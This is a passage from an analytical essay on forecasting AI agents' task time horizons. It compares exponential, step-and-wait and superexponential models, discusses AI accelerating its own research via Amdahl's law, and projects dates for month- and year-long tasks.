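expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes used, and τ the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from new shocks adding up. The τ² ÷ m term comes from having misjudged the growth rate, and it is the larger of the two whenever the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back. The horizon's fast phase is two and a half years old, so a forecast based on it alone would depend mainly on the estimated rate after early 2029.

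The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

So exponential forecasts are not usually too optimistic, and the table shows many slowdowns partly because of how its cases were selected. The data included some abrupt changes in trend, but these were too small and rare to make forecasting useless.

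They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, which is less encouraging for anyone forecasting time horizons. The cost of solar panels fell about 10% a year, with a typical shock of about 15%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell much faster, but a typical shock multiplied or divided it by 2.3.

Forecasts also improved as the researchers used more history, up to 16 years, the longest window for which they had enough data. That favours forecasting from METR's full series over using only the part since 2024. But the finding is an average over many technologies, and old data can mislead when a technology's trend has really changed. A 2015 forecast of training compute based on the trend before 2010 would have been far too low.

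Knowing more about what drives progress may not improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, in which costs fall with the total number of units ever produced. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Steps and waits

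Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, got much worse results from exponential curves. For 25 technologies, including light bulbs, printers and batteries, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale and tried to predict the last five years of each record. The table gives the median error of each method when it used no extra information about the market.

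| Method | Error (log scale) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 0.45 | 1.6x |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.3x |
| Steps and waits | 0.20 | 1.2x |

The third method is their own model, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. Forecasting no change worked well partly because many of the technologies improve slowly. Incandescent bulbs, for example, went almost 20 years between jumps. The test years, 2005 to 2009, also included a recession that affected all the technologies at once. Forecasting no change would work poorly for AI agents, whose horizon has doubled several times a year.

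The idea of steps and waits still helps in reading METR's chart. The flat year after GPT-4 was a wait, and a trend measured from the end of a wait looks too steep. The horizon doubled every 3.3 months from March 2024 to September 2026, but every 4.6 months if the wait is included.

Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improve faster. Incandescent bulbs, which date from 1879, improved about 1% a year, while LEDs, which date from 1965, improved about 9% a year. This fits the long record of computing, where the growth rate rose when a new technology took over.

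### AI that speeds up its own development

AI agents may differ from every technology in the table because they can do some of the research that improves them. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, a larger increase than many specialists had expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter TheZvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

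OpenAI's researchers also value their agents highly. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

But computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and processor performance still grew at a steady 52% a year for 17 years. One reason is that improvements usually get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling takes d times as much research as the last, and that over the same doubling, better tools make research s times as fast. Then

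next doubling time = current doubling time × d ÷ s

If s equals d, the feedback only cancels out the growing difficulty, and growth is exponential. For each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, s has to be 11% larger than d every time. Strong feedback can therefore coexist with a constant doubling time, which shrinks only if the feedback keeps outpacing the difficulty. The steady growth of processors suggests that s and d stayed roughly equal for 17 years, though rising budgets and new designs also contributed.

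The analogy with computers is weak because computers took over calculation while engineers still did most other work, whereas agents can write code, run experiments and fix their own mistakes. If agents eventually do nearly all of the research, s could become much larger than it ever was for computers.

How much of the research agents do matters more than how fast they do it. Even if Anthropic's employees are right that AI makes them about 12 times as productive at some tasks, the company as a whole may move only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 55% of the work 12-fold makes the whole twice as fast:

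1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

Even if that 55% took no time, the total speed-up would be only 2.2x, and any further acceleration would have to come from the other 45%.

At OpenAI, that remainder seems to include most of the ideas. Staff working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some working on the first stage, pre-training, had developed solutions with the company's Codex agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

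### Does a long enough horizon become unlimited?

The AI Futures Project makes the other argument that agents are different. It argues that a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

This assumes that such a system will arrive by some finite date, which is much of what the forecast is meant to establish. If the current trend could never produce one, that might be a reason to doubt that current methods lead to one, rather than to expect the trend to speed up.

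A very capable system might also have an extremely long but finite horizon, which plain exponential growth would reach fairly soon. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 1,000 years of human work in 4.7 years and a million years in 7.7. No task anyone cares about is that long, so such a horizon would be no different in practice from an infinite one.

A more practical version of the argument is that an agent that can do a week's work could do a year's work by completing one week-long task after another. The arithmetic depends on whether the agent can recognise its own failures:

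- **Without checking:** To finish 50 week-long tasks in a row half the time, the agent must succeed at each one 98.6% of the time (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). An agent that succeeds at half of them would almost never finish.
- **With perfect checking:** An agent that succeeds half the time can redo each failed week and needs two attempts per week on average. It can then finish a project of any length for about twice the cost.

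With reliable checking, the horizon could jump from a week to nearly unlimited, even if models got no better at week-long tasks. But checking unfinished research takes judgement, and models did worst on the judgement tasks in METR's November update. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

METR's week-long tasks are also easier to chain than a real week of work, because they are self-contained and have clear goals. Employers can learn a lot from a one-week trial because people who do well in it usually do well in the job. Current agents pass many tests that resemble such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs.

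### From week-long to year-long tasks

The practical difference between the readings is a matter of dates. The example below uses METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months and takes 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 167 hours for a month of work and 2,000 for a year:

- Doublings to month-long tasks: log₂(167 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.06
- Doublings to year-long tasks: log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.64

If the doubling time is constant, multiplying it by these numbers gives the wait. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

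| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3.6 months | 7.4 months (April 2027) | 20.3 months (May 2028) |
| Starts at 3.6 months, then shrinks by 10% each time | 7.0 months (April 2027) | 16.1 months (January 2028) |
| Returns to 7 months | 14.4 months (November 2027) | 39.5 months (December 2029) |

A constant doubling time and a shrinking one give dates for month-long tasks that are less than two weeks apart, too close for any measurement to distinguish. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 30 hours instead of 40 moves the projected date six weeks later, more than three times the gap between the two projections. If models become able to do month-long tasks in spring 2027,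 that would therefore be evidence against a return to the old rate, but almost no evidence about whether growth is superexponential.

The gap widens to four months for year-long tasks and grows quickly after that. In September 2027, the shrinking doubling time gives a horizon of 576 hours and the constant one gives 403, a ratio of 1.4. By September 2028, the ratio is nearly 14, and a year later the horizon under the shrinking doubling time reaches infinity. With errors as large as those for Claude Opus 4.6, the two readings would be hard to tell apart before 2028.

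The time horizon's growth could also fall below its old rate. After its burst of faster decline, the cost of sequencing took 1.65 times as long to halve as it had before the burst. If the time horizon followed the same pattern, it would double every 11 or 12 months and reach year-long tasks in early 2032.

All these dates are for METR's tasks at a 50% success rate. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks was only about 2.2 hours in October 2026 and had been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it would reach a month of work around May 2029 and a year of work in late 2030.
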